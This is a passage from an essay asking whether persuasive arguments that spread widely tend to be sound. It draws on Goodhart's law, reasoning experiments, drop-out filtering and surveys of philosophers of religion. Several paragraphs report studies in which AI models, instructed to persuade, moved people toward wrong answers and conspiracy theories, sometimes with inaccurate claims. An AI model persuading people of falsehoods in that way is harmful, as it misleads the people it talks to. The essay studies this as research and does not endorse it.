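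This is because a sound argument must be 2.5 standard deviations above its group's mean to score 3, while an unsound one needs to be only 2 above. The same share of each group, about one argument in six, scores above 1.5. The table shows the share of survivors that are sound for three amounts of scatter in the unsound group. All the figures are illustrative, not measured.

| People retell arguments scoring above | Unsound arguments vary more (1.5) | Both vary equally (1) | Unsound arguments vary less (0.75) |
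|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 66% | 77% |
| 2 | 42% | 75% | 95% |
| 3 | 21% | 82% | over 99% |

When both standard deviations are 1, stronger selection keeps raising the share of sound arguments, and about 82 per cent of those above 3 are sound. But if sound arguments are rare at the start, most survivors can still be unsound. With nine unsound arguments for each sound one, selection at 3 would raise the sound share from a tenth to only about a third.

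### Do unsound arguments vary more?

Unsound arguments may spread better than sound ones because facts don't constrain them. Someone who wants to argue soundly against a reservoir, for example, has to work with the seepage the engineer actually underestimated and the repairs the council actually paid for. Someone who doesn't care about the facts, or misremembers them, can blame anyone and claim any number of casualties. Most such inventions will be unpersuasive, but with so much freedom a few should suit the audience better than anything the facts allow.

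An unsound argument has to survive whatever checking its audience does, and the most spectacular falsehoods are often the easiest to catch. In a study by Heath and colleagues, students were less willing to pass on implausible legends. Some sound arguments can also be backed by a demonstration. A proof can leave a competent reader with no objection, and an inventor can show critics a working version of the machine they called impossible. Where such demonstrations are available, the most persuasive arguments may be sound.

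Research papers allow a rough comparison, with citations as the measure of spread. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* covered 45,144 articles on psychology and neuroscience. About one in eight contained a reporting error that changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. Those articles averaged 52.1 citations (standard deviation 111.7), compared with 46.8 (standard deviation 98.3) for the rest. The flawed articles' citation counts varied more, but almost exactly in proportion to their higher average, so this is weak evidence that errors make citation counts more variable.

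*Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible models published from 2013 to 2020 received 3.4 more citations on average than non-reproducible ones, with no difference in standard deviation. Neither comparison settles whether selection for spread favours true conclusions, because both describe the whole group, while strong selection depends on the few arguments at the top. The answer probably differs between subjects, depending on how much checking goes on.

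### Goodhart's law

The reversal in the first column of the table illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people optimise it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when officials use them for control. Persuasiveness can serve as a measure of soundness, because listeners often can't check an argument directly and go by whether it convinces them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, mostly imagine a regulator who keeps whatever scores above a threshold, but they also count evolution as a source of the same pressure, so nobody has to be optimising on purpose.

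Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law, two of which require only selection. In the regressional form, which they regard as unavoidable with any inexact measure, selecting by the measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average at basketball, but not as exceptional at it as they are in height. Similarly, if sound arguments are more persuasive on average than unsound ones, and both groups vary equally in persuasiveness, the most persuasive arguments are more often sound than the rest, though some rank so high because of a vivid phrase or a lucky example.

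The extremal form is worse, because selection reaches cases so unusual that the ordinary relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, grew to that height because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. In the illustration where unsound arguments vary more, an argument that scores −1 for persuasiveness has a 38 per cent chance of being sound. The chance rises to 62 per cent at a score of 0.9, then falls to 33 per cent at 3 and 10 per cent at 4. More than two-thirds of all arguments score below 0.9, so someone who studied ordinary arguments could correctly conclude that the more persuasive ones are more often sound, but this rule would fail for the few arguments that everyone ends up hearing.

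El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the true goal plus a gap, and ask what happens to the goal among the highest-scoring cases. The result depends on how often the gap takes extreme values. If the gap is normally distributed, the measure loses its connection with the goal only very slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the gap has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, selection helps at first, but past some point the goal falls back to where it would have been without selection. For heavy-tailed gaps, they estimate that keeping less than about the top half of cases can do harm even when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9.

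Their worst case resembles the unequal groups of arguments. The gap has the same average and variance whatever the value of the goal, but it takes more extreme values where the goal is low. As selection becomes stronger, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. So besides showing that sound and unsound arguments have equal standard deviations, one would need to show that unsound arguments don't produce more of the rare, overwhelmingly persuasive cases.

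Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found a milder outcome, which they call benign, when the goal and the gap between measure and goal are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the gap. Among the top cases, the correlation between measure and goal fades to zero, yet the goal keeps rising. An audience in that position couldn't reliably rank the best few arguments, but would still do well to choose from among them.

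### Conditions under which spread follows truth

Selection for spread is more likely to favour true conclusions when feedback is quick, errors have serious consequences, people can check the steps of an argument, and rivals have reason to object. These conditions make sound arguments spread faster on average and remove some of the extremely persuasive unsound ones.

Quick feedback matters because an unsound argument can spread widely before anyone discovers the error. If the number of people repeating it grows by 10% a week, it will have about 1.5 times as many tellers after four weeks and 142 times as many after a year. A plumber who is wrong about why a boiler failed will usually know by that evening, while an economist who is wrong about a pension reform may have retired before the evidence comes in.

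Selection for spread favours true conclusions only when errors harm the people who decide what to believe and repeat. A builder who accepts a bad argument about the strength of a beam may lose his business, but a voter who accepts a bad argument about tariffs loses almost nothing, since one vote rarely changes the policy. Some errors are also more harmful than their opposites. Villagers who wrongly believe that a mushroom is poisonous only miss a meal, but they may die if they wrongly believe it is safe. We should therefore expect false warnings about mushrooms to last much longer than false reassurances.

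Listeners who can check the steps of an argument can reject it without waiting to see what happens. A mathematical proof is the clearest case, and a computer model that others can run comes fairly close. But many arguments depend at some point on a judgement about what people intend or what would have happened otherwise, which listeners can only find plausible or not. Even when listeners can check an argument, they may not do it well.

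Rivals are more likely to check an argument, because people who already like its conclusion have little reason to look for flaws. For this checking to favour true conclusions, the objections must also reach the people spreading the argument. Nettle gives the example of populist policies that appeal on first hearing but fail under sustained argument. Whether they spread depends on the ratio of reasoned conversations to sound bites in a particular network.

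Social science has professional critics and published methods, but it meets the conditions only in part. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated studies from 164 papers with new evidence, and 49.3 per cent of the papers held up by the usual statistical test. A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, because the second study can also be at fault. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, found that among 80 papers from leading journals, those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. The study of citation counts and research quality found no relationship between citations and replication success in a broader set of 190 attempts, some of which researchers had picked for themselves. On either result, selection by citation did little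 to favour reliable findings.

Corrections were also slow to take effect. Among the failed papers Serra-Garcia and Gneezy examined, only 12 per cent of new citations made after the replications appeared mentioned the failure, and the citation gap did not change significantly. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) found a decline in a larger sample of 228 papers, but it averaged only 14 per cent over fourteen years.

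Before the replications in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's sample, researchers in the field bet on which findings would hold up. They stood to lose money if they were wrong, and they predicted the results well. Reviewers and editors with similar expertise had still approved the doubtful papers, so lack of expertise doesn't seem to be the main reason those papers were published. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers lower their standards when a result is interesting, though their data can't establish this.

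## Do listeners weed out bad arguments?

Selection can favour true conclusions only if somebody discards the bad arguments, and in ordinary conversation that has to be the listeners. Psychologists use the term epistemic vigilance for the checks people apply to what others tell them, such as how far to trust the source and whether the reasons are coherent. In 2001 Dan Sperber argued that a good deal of falsehood gets past listeners even when communication is working normally. Ten years later, however, he and the psychologist Hugo Mercier argued that people judge one another's arguments fairly well.

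### Biased speakers and demanding listeners

People find reasons for what they already believe, overlook reasons against it, and fail simple logic puzzles. These failures are odd if reasoning exists to help individuals find the truth on their own. *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) proposes that its function is to devise arguments that persuade other people and to evaluate the arguments they offer.

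If they are right, bias in producing arguments isn't much of a defect. Suppose two sisters disagree about selling their late parents' house. Each can save effort by looking only for reasons on her own side, because the other will supply the rest. Each can also start with the first reason that comes to mind and improve it if her sister objects. But a sister who accepts a bad reason may lose the house or be stuck with it, so she has an incentive to judge the other's reasons more strictly than her own. Good reasons should then tend to win, as long as the sisters disagree and both care about getting it right.

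The theory also predicts that reasoning can go wrong when nobody disagrees. According to *Why Do Humans Reason?*, people who reason because they expect to have to defend an opinion can distort their evaluations and hold on to mistaken beliefs. They also tend to favour conclusions they can find arguments for, even when others are better. Someone thinking alone may therefore lean towards a conclusion merely because many persuasive arguments for it are already in circulation.

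### Sperber's arms race

Sperber's 2001 paper contrasts the interests of speakers and listeners. A speaker benefits from being believed, whether or not his message is true. A listener gains by believing a true message, loses by believing a false one, and gets nothing from a message he rejects. People will exploit him if he trusts everyone, but he will miss a lot of useful information if he trusts no one. Neither speakers nor listeners have a single policy that is best in all circumstances.

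Sperber thinks the risk of losing credibility only partly keeps speakers honest. People go on believing relatives, colleagues and politicians whom they have caught lying, and often they are right to. Each person knows things that nobody else can report, and a lie on one occasion is weak evidence of a lie on another. For example, a man who lied about where he spent Friday evening is probably telling the truth when he says he can smell gas.

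Listeners have to adjust their trust to the person, the subject and the situation. They can watch for signs of insincerity, consider whether the speaker wishes them well, and check whether the message is consistent with itself and with what they already know. Checking for consistency catches many liars, because a false story has to fit more and more facts as it grows. Sperber suggests that people evolved this kind of checking as a defence against deception, and that it started an arms race.

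Speakers responded by showing listeners the coherence they were looking for. A speaker could say that a bridge was unsafe because the flood had shifted a pier, and that anyone could see the crack from the bank. Sperber thinks words such as "therefore", "since" and "but" may have developed for this purpose. Listeners then got better at examining arguments, and speakers got better at constructing them. Some speakers learned to offer what looked like good reasons when they had none. This is harder than lying, but people have complained about it since the time of the Sophists in ancient Greece.

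Bad arguments can pass for good ones because checking takes a lot of effort. Listeners have to follow the words and test the reasoning at the speed of speech, and speakers usually leave some of their premises unstated. Listeners therefore stop checking when going further seems likely to take more effort than it's worth. To persuade them, an argument has to withstand only the checking they actually do.

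The evolutionary story is speculative, but the point about checking doesn't depend on it and applies even when nobody is faking anything. Suppose an argument has ten steps, one of them mistaken, and each listener checks three. If listeners choose their steps at random, each has a 70 per cent chance of missing the mistake, but the chance that ten listeners all miss it is only about 3 per cent. If they all check the same three steps, perhaps because those concern familiar things, they will all miss a mistake in the other seven, however many listeners there are. Versions with mistakes in the familiar steps will die out, and the flawed versions that survive will have their mistakes in the steps people don't check. An argument that has satisfied thousands of critical people may therefore have passed far fewer than thousands of independent tests.

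### Two puzzles

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested the hopeful view with two puzzles that most people get wrong. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people say ten, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

In the other puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, but most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at John. If she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

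These puzzles are hard tests for an argument because the wrong answers come naturally and people feel sure of them. In the first experiment, 226 first-year students in Lyon, in twelve groups of 11 to 25, gave five answers to each puzzle while working alone. Those who were still wrong by then rated their confidence at an average of 8.0 out of 10 for the bat and ball, and 8.8 for Paul and Linda. Students in six of the groups then discussed the puzzles with their neighbours, while those in the other six could show each other their answers but couldn't talk.

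When groups could talk, students who understood the right answer convinced their neighbours, who convinced others, until the whole group accepted it. This happened even in groups where only two of 14 students, or three of 24, had started with the right answer. In the silent groups, right answers increased no faster than when the students were working alone. The experimenters had asked the groups to reach a consensus, which may have made students readier to give way, but the silent groups had the same instruction. Discussion can spread a good argument that someone already has, but it didn't produce one in a group where nobody had the right answer at the start.

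### Retelling an argument in writing

The second set of experiments tested whether a written argument stays persuasive when people pass it on. Claidière and colleagues gave the Paul and Linda puzzle to 423 people online. The first generation of 30 people wrote arguments for their answers. People in the next generation answered the puzzle, read a correct argument from the first, and could then change their answer and write an argument. This continued for eight generations. The arguments persuaded people as well at the end as at the beginning, and the share of readers who could write out a complete argument themselves did not decline.

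The experimenters, however, passed on only complete and correct arguments, written by people who had started with the usual wrong answer. In ordinary retelling, the flawed versions they discarded would have kept circulating. The experiment shows that people who have understood an argument can explain it as well as the person who convinced them, but not that the argument would have survived eight retellings without the experimenters' filtering.

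In a further experiment, 295 people read either a complete argument or an incomplete one, such as a remark that the answer would be the same whatever Linda's marital status. Complete arguments changed 49.6 per cent of wrong answers, and incomplete ones changed 22.2 per cent. But 18 of the 26 people convinced by an incomplete argument then wrote out a complete one. People who rebuild a story from memory may introduce errors, such as turning a leaking dam into a failed one. These 18 people instead filled in the missing step, because anyone who understands the puzzle can work it out.

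Although the repair rate is encouraging, only 32.8 per cent of readers who started with the wrong answer and read a complete argument both changed their answer and wrote a complete argument. Each person who holds the argument would therefore have to reach about three such readers to keep the number of holders steady.

Claidière and colleagues built a model to see what follows from figures like these. In each generation, one person in ten finds the correct argument alone, and everyone else hears one argument from someone in the previous generation. Let c be the share of people who have the correct argument, and t the chance that someone who is wrong will accept it on hearing it and be able to pass it on. Then:

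next c = 0.1 + 0.9 × t × c

The share settles at 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9t). It is about 53 per cent when t is 0.9, so a correct argument reaches a majority only if transmission is nearly perfect. When t is a third, roughly the rate in the experiment, the share is about 14 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent expected if people never spoke. Hearing more arguments raises the share considerably. If everyone hears three, it is about half when t is 0.5 and about 29 per cent when t is a third.

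The students in Lyon did much better, probably because they could raise their own objections and hear the replies. A reader who doesn't see why Linda's marital status is irrelevant can't ask for an explanation. People mostly encounter long arguments about politics or science in writing or from a speaker they can't question, so they lose much of the benefit of discussion.

### Majorities and authorities

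People might instead accept a surprising answer because most others hold it or because an expert vouches for it. Claidière and colleagues told some participants that 45 out of 50 earlier participants had chosen the right answer, and told others that 45 had chosen the wrong one. Without arguments, nobody who had given the usual wrong answer switched to the right one in either case. When they also saw an argument for each answer, 62 per cent switched if the majority was right and 47 per cent if it was wrong. The experiment was too small to show whether that difference was real.

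Authority persuaded more people, though less often than authority and argument together. When the experimenters told people only the correct answer, 39 per cent of those who had been wrong accepted it, compared with 78 per cent when the experimenters also gave the argument. But only seven of the 22 people who accepted the answer on authority alone could explain why it was right. Nobody mentioned the experimenters as a reason, and when other participants were shown a note saying that the experimenters had confirmed the answer, only four out of 28 changed their minds. Authority therefore persuaded some people who heard the answer directly from the experimenters, but few beyond them.

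Outside the laboratory, authority does spread some surprising conclusions widely. Claidière and colleagues acknowledge that most people believe scientific theories because they trust teachers and scientists. Schools can repeat a conclusion to each new generation, whereas the experimenters gave theirs once. Many people therefore hold true beliefs they couldn't give a good argument for, and a belief's popularity is weak evidence that many people have checked it.

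### Demonstration and judgement

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished intellective problems, which have an answer that people can demonstrate to one another, from judgemental questions, which don't. In 1986 he and his colleague Ellis set out what a demonstration requires. The group must share the rules of the subject, such as arithmetic, and must have enough information. Someone with the right answer must be able and willing to explain it, and the others must know enough to recognise it as right.

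The two puzzles meet all these conditions. All the information is on the page, and anyone can add five cents to $1.05. Whether a town should build a reservoir is a judgemental question, because people who agree on the cost may still disagree about the value of a footpath or the chance of a drought. Many disputes of fact are also judgemental in practice. Whether a minister lied has a correct answer, but the people arguing about it may be unable to show one another what it is.

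Claidière and colleagues suggest that their results may extend to revolutionary theories in mathematics and science. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, for example, says that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Mathematicians accepted it quickly, although it contradicted ideas on which leading mathematicians had staked their careers. This is a good example but an unusually favourable one, because Gödel had a proof and his readers had the training to follow it.

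Demonstrability also depends on who is listening. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used 30 questions about science, logic and probability, all with correct answers. In their first experiment, the last question each student discussed was one they had felt least sure about. GPT-4.5, an AI model told to be as persuasive as possible, argued for the opposite answer. It changed students' answers 76 per cent of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 82 per cent when it argued for a wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

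The mathematical model of Claidière, Trouche and Mercier assumes that people who have the right answer never give it up for a wrong one. That may be reasonable for people who understand the puzzle and face ordinary opponents. But the students in the 2026 experiment had often guessed, and they faced a fluent opponent alone, on subjects they couldn't easily check.

Some false positions were still hard to defend. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its tenth-day size. The answer is day nine, and when the AI had to argue for day five, it gave in 54 per cent of the time. It never gave in on 11 of the 30 questions. As Sperber's account suggests, a falsehood is much easier to maintain when it doesn't contradict something the listener can work out.

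### Do accurate claims persuade better?

In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues used questions on which people felt confident, rightly or wrongly. The adviser was either another participant or GPT-5. Human advisers persuaded people 65 per cent of the time when they argued for the truth and 33 per cent when they argued for a falsehood. For GPT-5, the figures were 78 and 63 per cent, though this smaller gap could be due to chance. The researchers then pooled the AI conversations from all four experiments. They estimated that arguing for the truth gave the AI an advantage of about one percentage point with people who were 50 per cent confident in their initial answers, and about 17 points with people who were 90 per cent confident.

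Almost all of this advantage came from people who were already right and confident, and who therefore resisted being misled. People who were confidently wrong changed their minds nearly as often as people who were hesitantly wrong. So the listeners seem to have relied more on comparing the argument with what they already knew than on detecting bad reasoning. That helps with familiar subjects but offers little protection on new ones.

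Listeners can also reach a true conclusion after hearing an unsound argument. Human advisers made false statements in 35 per cent of the conversations in which they were arguing for the correct answer. One said that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

Conspiracy theories are closer to the judgemental kind of question, because hardly anyone can check the evidence directly. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then argued either for or against it. The first of three studies used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.7 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy as slightly stronger.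 The standard model produced similar changes in belief.

Arguments against the theory were twice as likely as arguments for it to produce a very large change, of 40 points or more (16 per cent of people compared with 8 per cent), a difference the averages don't show. Not every conspiracy theory is false, so the split between arguments for and against only roughly matches the split between false and true.

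The result changed when Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate claims. Arguments against the conspiracy still lowered belief by 11.2 points, while arguments for it raised belief by only 4.8. Part of the gap arose because the AI, in setting out the facts, sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to support. In conversations where it argued its assigned side, truth still had an advantage of about three points. This advantage appeared when the AI had to keep to the facts, whereas listeners had done little to favor truth when it could say anything.

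Accurate claims can still mislead. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy rose by 8 to 13 points, depending on the study. A speaker can mention the suspicious facts and leave out the dull ones that explain them. Cultural selection could have the same effect without anyone intending it, if people remember that a witness changed his story but forget that he did so because he had confused two dates.

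After the first study, the participants who had heard the case for the conspiracy learned that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief in the conspiracy then fell by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. This fits Mercier and Sperber's theory, which predicts that people judge well in discussions where both sides speak, though learning that the AI had misled them may have reduced their belief as much as the corrections did.

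Research on politics suggests that listeners respond strongly to the number of claims and only weakly, if at all, to their accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political positions, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Conversations with more factual claims were generally more persuasive. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

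Part of this experiment reproduced selection for persuasiveness on a small scale. For each reply, some models generated at least a dozen candidates, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made the open models that the researchers had trained for conversation 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have made the chosen replies more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that more inaccurate claims increased persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive either, though this was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy probably fell because the models were trying to include more information, and listeners did not penalise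 them for the errors.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found much the same in arguments about British policy, where the persuaders were laypeople, champion debaters and AI models. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

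Thirteen averages can't show that making more claims causes persuasion. Champion debaters who trained against the AI made 54 per cent more factual claims afterwards, but they became at most slightly more persuasive. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Selection depends on which arguments people remember and repeat, and nobody knows whether they remember and repeat accurate ones for longer.

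### Arguments about the future

A long argument about the future usually contains some steps that listeners can check and others that they have to judge. Suppose the reservoir's supporters say that demand for water will grow by 2 per cent a year, that the present supply can stretch to meet a rise of 40 per cent, and that the town will therefore run short within 25 years. Anyone can check with a calculator that 2 per cent a year comes to 64 per cent over 25 years, and can look up how fast demand has grown so far. But whether that growth will continue is a matter of judgement, and the conclusion depends on it. At 1 per cent a year, demand would rise by only 28 per cent and the town would have enough water. Whether an occasional shortage would be worse than losing the valley is also a judgement, but one about values.

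Arguments about advanced AI also mix claims that listeners can check with claims they have to judge. One can show fairly easily, in a simple model, that a system pursuing almost any goal will usually achieve less of it if it is switched off. But listeners have to judge whether companies will build systems that pursue goals so single-mindedly, and whether people would notice the danger in time. People who think the danger is remote often argue that engineers have made other technologies safe by fixing faults as they appeared. Listeners can check the historical examples, but have to judge whether AI will be similar.

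Listeners should be fairly good at removing errors of logic and arithmetic from either case, at least where people who disagree can question each other. They will be worse at removing mistaken judgements, so persuasive but wrong judgements are the most likely to survive. A reader who checks the arithmetic and finds it correct may also trust the forecast more than they should, though none of these experiments tested that.

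Listeners could instead judge arguers by their record, but only if they know how earlier claims turned out. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI adviser was either right or wrong about four questions, then argued against an answer that the listener had confidently got right. When listeners had learned the correct answers along the way, the adviser misled 67 per cent of them after a good record and only 21 per cent after a bad one. When they hadn't, it misled 38 per cent after a good record and 48 per cent after a bad one, a difference that could be due to chance. People listening to forecasts about the next thirty years are mostly in the same position as the listeners who never learned the answers.

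## Why can a weak case look unbeatable to those who know it best?

People who can't judge a long argument, or look up how often its supporters have been right, may ask those who have studied it. This works badly if people who like the argument are more likely to study it. People who find an early step unconvincing usually stop listening, so those who know the whole case are mostly believers. This process, called drop-out filtering, sorts people instead of arguments, and it can happen even if the argument never changes.

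### Trammell's model

The economist Philip Trammell described the process in a blog post quoted in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025). Someone meets an unusual claim, such as that Sikhism is true or that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, and hears a first round of arguments. If they seem too weak, she leaves. Otherwise she explains what still bothers her, a believer replies with a second round, and so on. Trammell assumes that an argument's apparent strength is its true strength plus a random error that averages zero. After a few rounds, most of the remaining listeners may believe the claim because those who happened to find the early arguments weak have left.

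Suppose a thousand people start listening to a case that has five steps and needs all of them. Each step convinces 80 per cent of the people who hear it, and accepting one step makes a person no more or less likely to accept the next.

| Step | People who hear it | People who reject it and leave | Share of its hearers who end up accepting the whole case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 33% |
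| 2 | 800 | 160 | 41% |
| 3 | 640 | 128 | 51% |
| 4 | 512 | 102 | 64% |
| 5 | 410 | 82 | 80% |

At the end, 328 of the thousand people accept the whole case, the same number as if everyone had heard all five steps. But among the 410 who know the whole case, believers outnumber sceptics by four to one. A survey would show belief rising steadily with knowledge of the argument, and readers could easily but wrongly conclude that learning more had changed people's minds.

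The believers can also dismiss their critics easily. The 672 sceptics hold five different objections, and 80 per cent of the people who have heard the relevant step reject each one. Trammell thinks this is the more disturbing result, because a believer can truthfully say of any sceptic's objection that a large majority of the people who know the answer to it reject it. Yet two-thirds of the original thousand balked at some step.

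The case is weak if each step also has an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, because the conclusion then has only a 33 per cent chance of following from true premises. Adding steps lowers that chance without making believers any less secure. With ten such steps, only 11 per cent of people would accept the whole case, but 80 per cent of those who reached the last step would still accept it.

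### What the result depends on

The example assumes that the steps form a chain. If they were five separate arguments, any one of which would establish the conclusion, only about one person in 3,000 would find none of them convincing. Sceptics who left after the first would then have missed the argument that would have persuaded them. Real cases often mix chained steps with separate arguments, and believers and sceptics may disagree about which they are looking at.

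It also assumes that people leave at the first step they reject. In a comment on Noosphere89's post, Charlie Steiner suggests that people instead sample all the arguments at different rates and get fed up with the whole thing, but he doubts this changes much. He seems right, as long as unconvinced people leave sooner than convinced ones. If everyone stayed to the end, the gap between the well-informed and the rest would disappear.

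The least realistic assumption is that a person's reactions to different steps are unrelated. Someone who accepts one speculative step is probably more willing than average to accept another. Suppose half the population is easily convinced and accepts each step 95 per cent of the time, while the other half accepts each step 65 per cent of the time. The average is still 80 per cent, but 44 per cent of the population would accept the whole case, up from 33, and agreement among those who hear the last step rises to 90 per cent. About 82 per cent of those people come from the easily convinced half, so the audience for the last step is much easier to convince than the audience for the first. In the extreme case, where anyone who accepts the first step accepts them all, 80 per cent of the population would be persuaded and everyone who reached the last step would agree with it.

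We can't tell from the arithmetic why some people are easier to convince. They may be credulous, or share a temperament or political outlook with the people who made the argument. They may also understand the subject better, in which case the final audience's judgment is the one to trust.

### How a bad step can protect the others

The commentator 1a3orn, quoted in a comment on the same post, argues that a movement whose argument has a particularly implausible early step can expect fewer objections to the later steps, because the likely critics have already left. An abrasive leader could have the same effect, since few outsiders would bother to read him and his followers would conclude that nobody can refute him. 1a3orn thinks blind selection among belief systems would produce this structure whatever their members intended.

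This happens only if people's reactions to different steps are related. If they were unrelated, a bad first step would drive away future believers and future critics in equal proportion. But suppose that, in the population that is half easily convinced, the first step is replaced with one that 40 per cent of the easily convinced and only 5 per cent of the others accept. With the original first step, a thousand people yield 445 believers and 355 critics who accept that step but reject a later one. With the bad step, they yield 167 believers and 58 such critics. The number of these critics for every ten believers falls from eight to between three and four.

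Having fewer critics may matter even more than the ratio suggests, because someone only has to write a good refutation once. If one later critic in a hundred would write one, the chance of at least one refutation falls from 97 to 44 per cent. But the movement has also lost well over half its recruits, so selection for spread would favour the bad step only if critics do a great deal of damage, for instance by persuading existing believers to leave. 1a3orn offers no data, and a fair test would have to include movements that died out because of their absurd doctrines.

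1a3orn compares such movements to advance-fee scams, in which a stranger promises a share of a fortune if the victim first sends some money. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley explains why the emails mention Nigeria even though many people associate it with fraud. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but the scammer has to correspond with everyone who replies, and wastes that effort on anyone who becomes suspicious before paying. An absurd story puts off almost everyone except the most gullible.

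An absurd email can earn a scammer more than a plausible one. Suppose each correspondence costs him $20 and each victim pays $1,000. If a plausible email brings a thousand replies and ten payments, he takes in $10,000 but spends $20,000, losing $10,000. If an absurd one brings only fifty replies and eight payments, he takes in $8,000 and spends $1,000, making $7,000.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Many scammers may say they are in Nigeria because they are, and have friends there who can produce documents or impersonate officials. Newcomers may also have copied the format from people who had done well with it. Such copying is cultural selection and needs no deliberate plan to filter victims, so it is closer to what 1a3orn has in mind. But it could preserve the format even if the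 filtering achieved nothing. The comparison is also imperfect because a scammer can live off a few victims, while most movements want members.

### Philosophers of religion

The philosophy of religion offers a partial test of the model because philosophers choose whether to specialise in it and surveys have recorded what they believe. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers, 78 per cent of specialists in the field who took a side on God's existence favoured theism, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. No question in the survey had a larger gap between specialists and non-specialists.

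A smaller survey in 2009 had found much the same, and the philosopher Edward Feser offered two explanations on the blog What's Wrong with the World (2009). Atheists would say that people who already believed in God had entered the field in large numbers. Alternatively, the philosophers who best understand the arguments for God may be the most likely to find them convincing.

Specialists in medieval and Renaissance philosophy also read such arguments for a living, but only 29.4 per cent of them favoured theism in the figures that Feser (2009) reproduced. That is twice the share in the profession as a whole but far below the 72.3 per cent among philosophers of religion, which suggests that familiarity with Aquinas isn't enough to produce belief. This is weak evidence, since the group was probably small and some of its members must work on other topics.

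Better evidence comes from asking specialists about their pasts. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, surveyed 139 philosophers of religion, of whom 85 were theists. When asked why they had entered the field, 43.9 per cent of respondents mentioned a religious upbringing or identity. Seventeen had moved from belief to non-belief and thirteen the other way. Only 11 of the 85 theists were former atheists or agnostics, so most of the theists seem to have believed before they entered the field, as the drop-out model predicts.

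The same figures look different if we sort people by their starting view. This count leaves out those whose views fit neither camp and assumes that anyone not known to have switched sides kept the kind of view they began with. About 86 people started as believers, and 12 of them (14 per cent) are now atheists or agnostics. About 32 started as non-believers, and 11 of them (34 per cent) are now theists. Non-believers were therefore more likely to change sides, as Feser's second reading would lead us to expect.

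The sample contains only people who stayed in the field. It leaves out any atheist who studied the arguments for God, thought them poor and moved to the philosophy of physics, and any believer who lost both her faith and her interest in the subject. If unconvinced atheists leave more often, the 34 per cent is too high, and nobody knows by how much. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own histories, and some of the changes happened when they were undergraduates. To settle the matter, researchers would have to question students before they had heard the arguments and again years later, including those who had dropped the subject.

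Study does seem to have some effect apart from prior belief. First Things' *Arguments for Believers* quotes De Cruz on an earlier survey in which philosophers rated arguments about God. She first thought the results mainly showed theists and atheists favouring their own side's arguments, but a closer analysis convinced her that specialising in the philosophy of religion also affected how people rated many of them.

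The other philosophers are not neutral judges either. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that undergraduates often find philosophy hostile to religion, so believers are less likely to continue with it. Filtering would then partly explain the profession's atheist majority too. This is plausible, though the essay gives no figures for how many believers leave. If both groups are filtered, the gap in belief between them is weak evidence about God, and a reader can't solve the problem by trusting the larger group.

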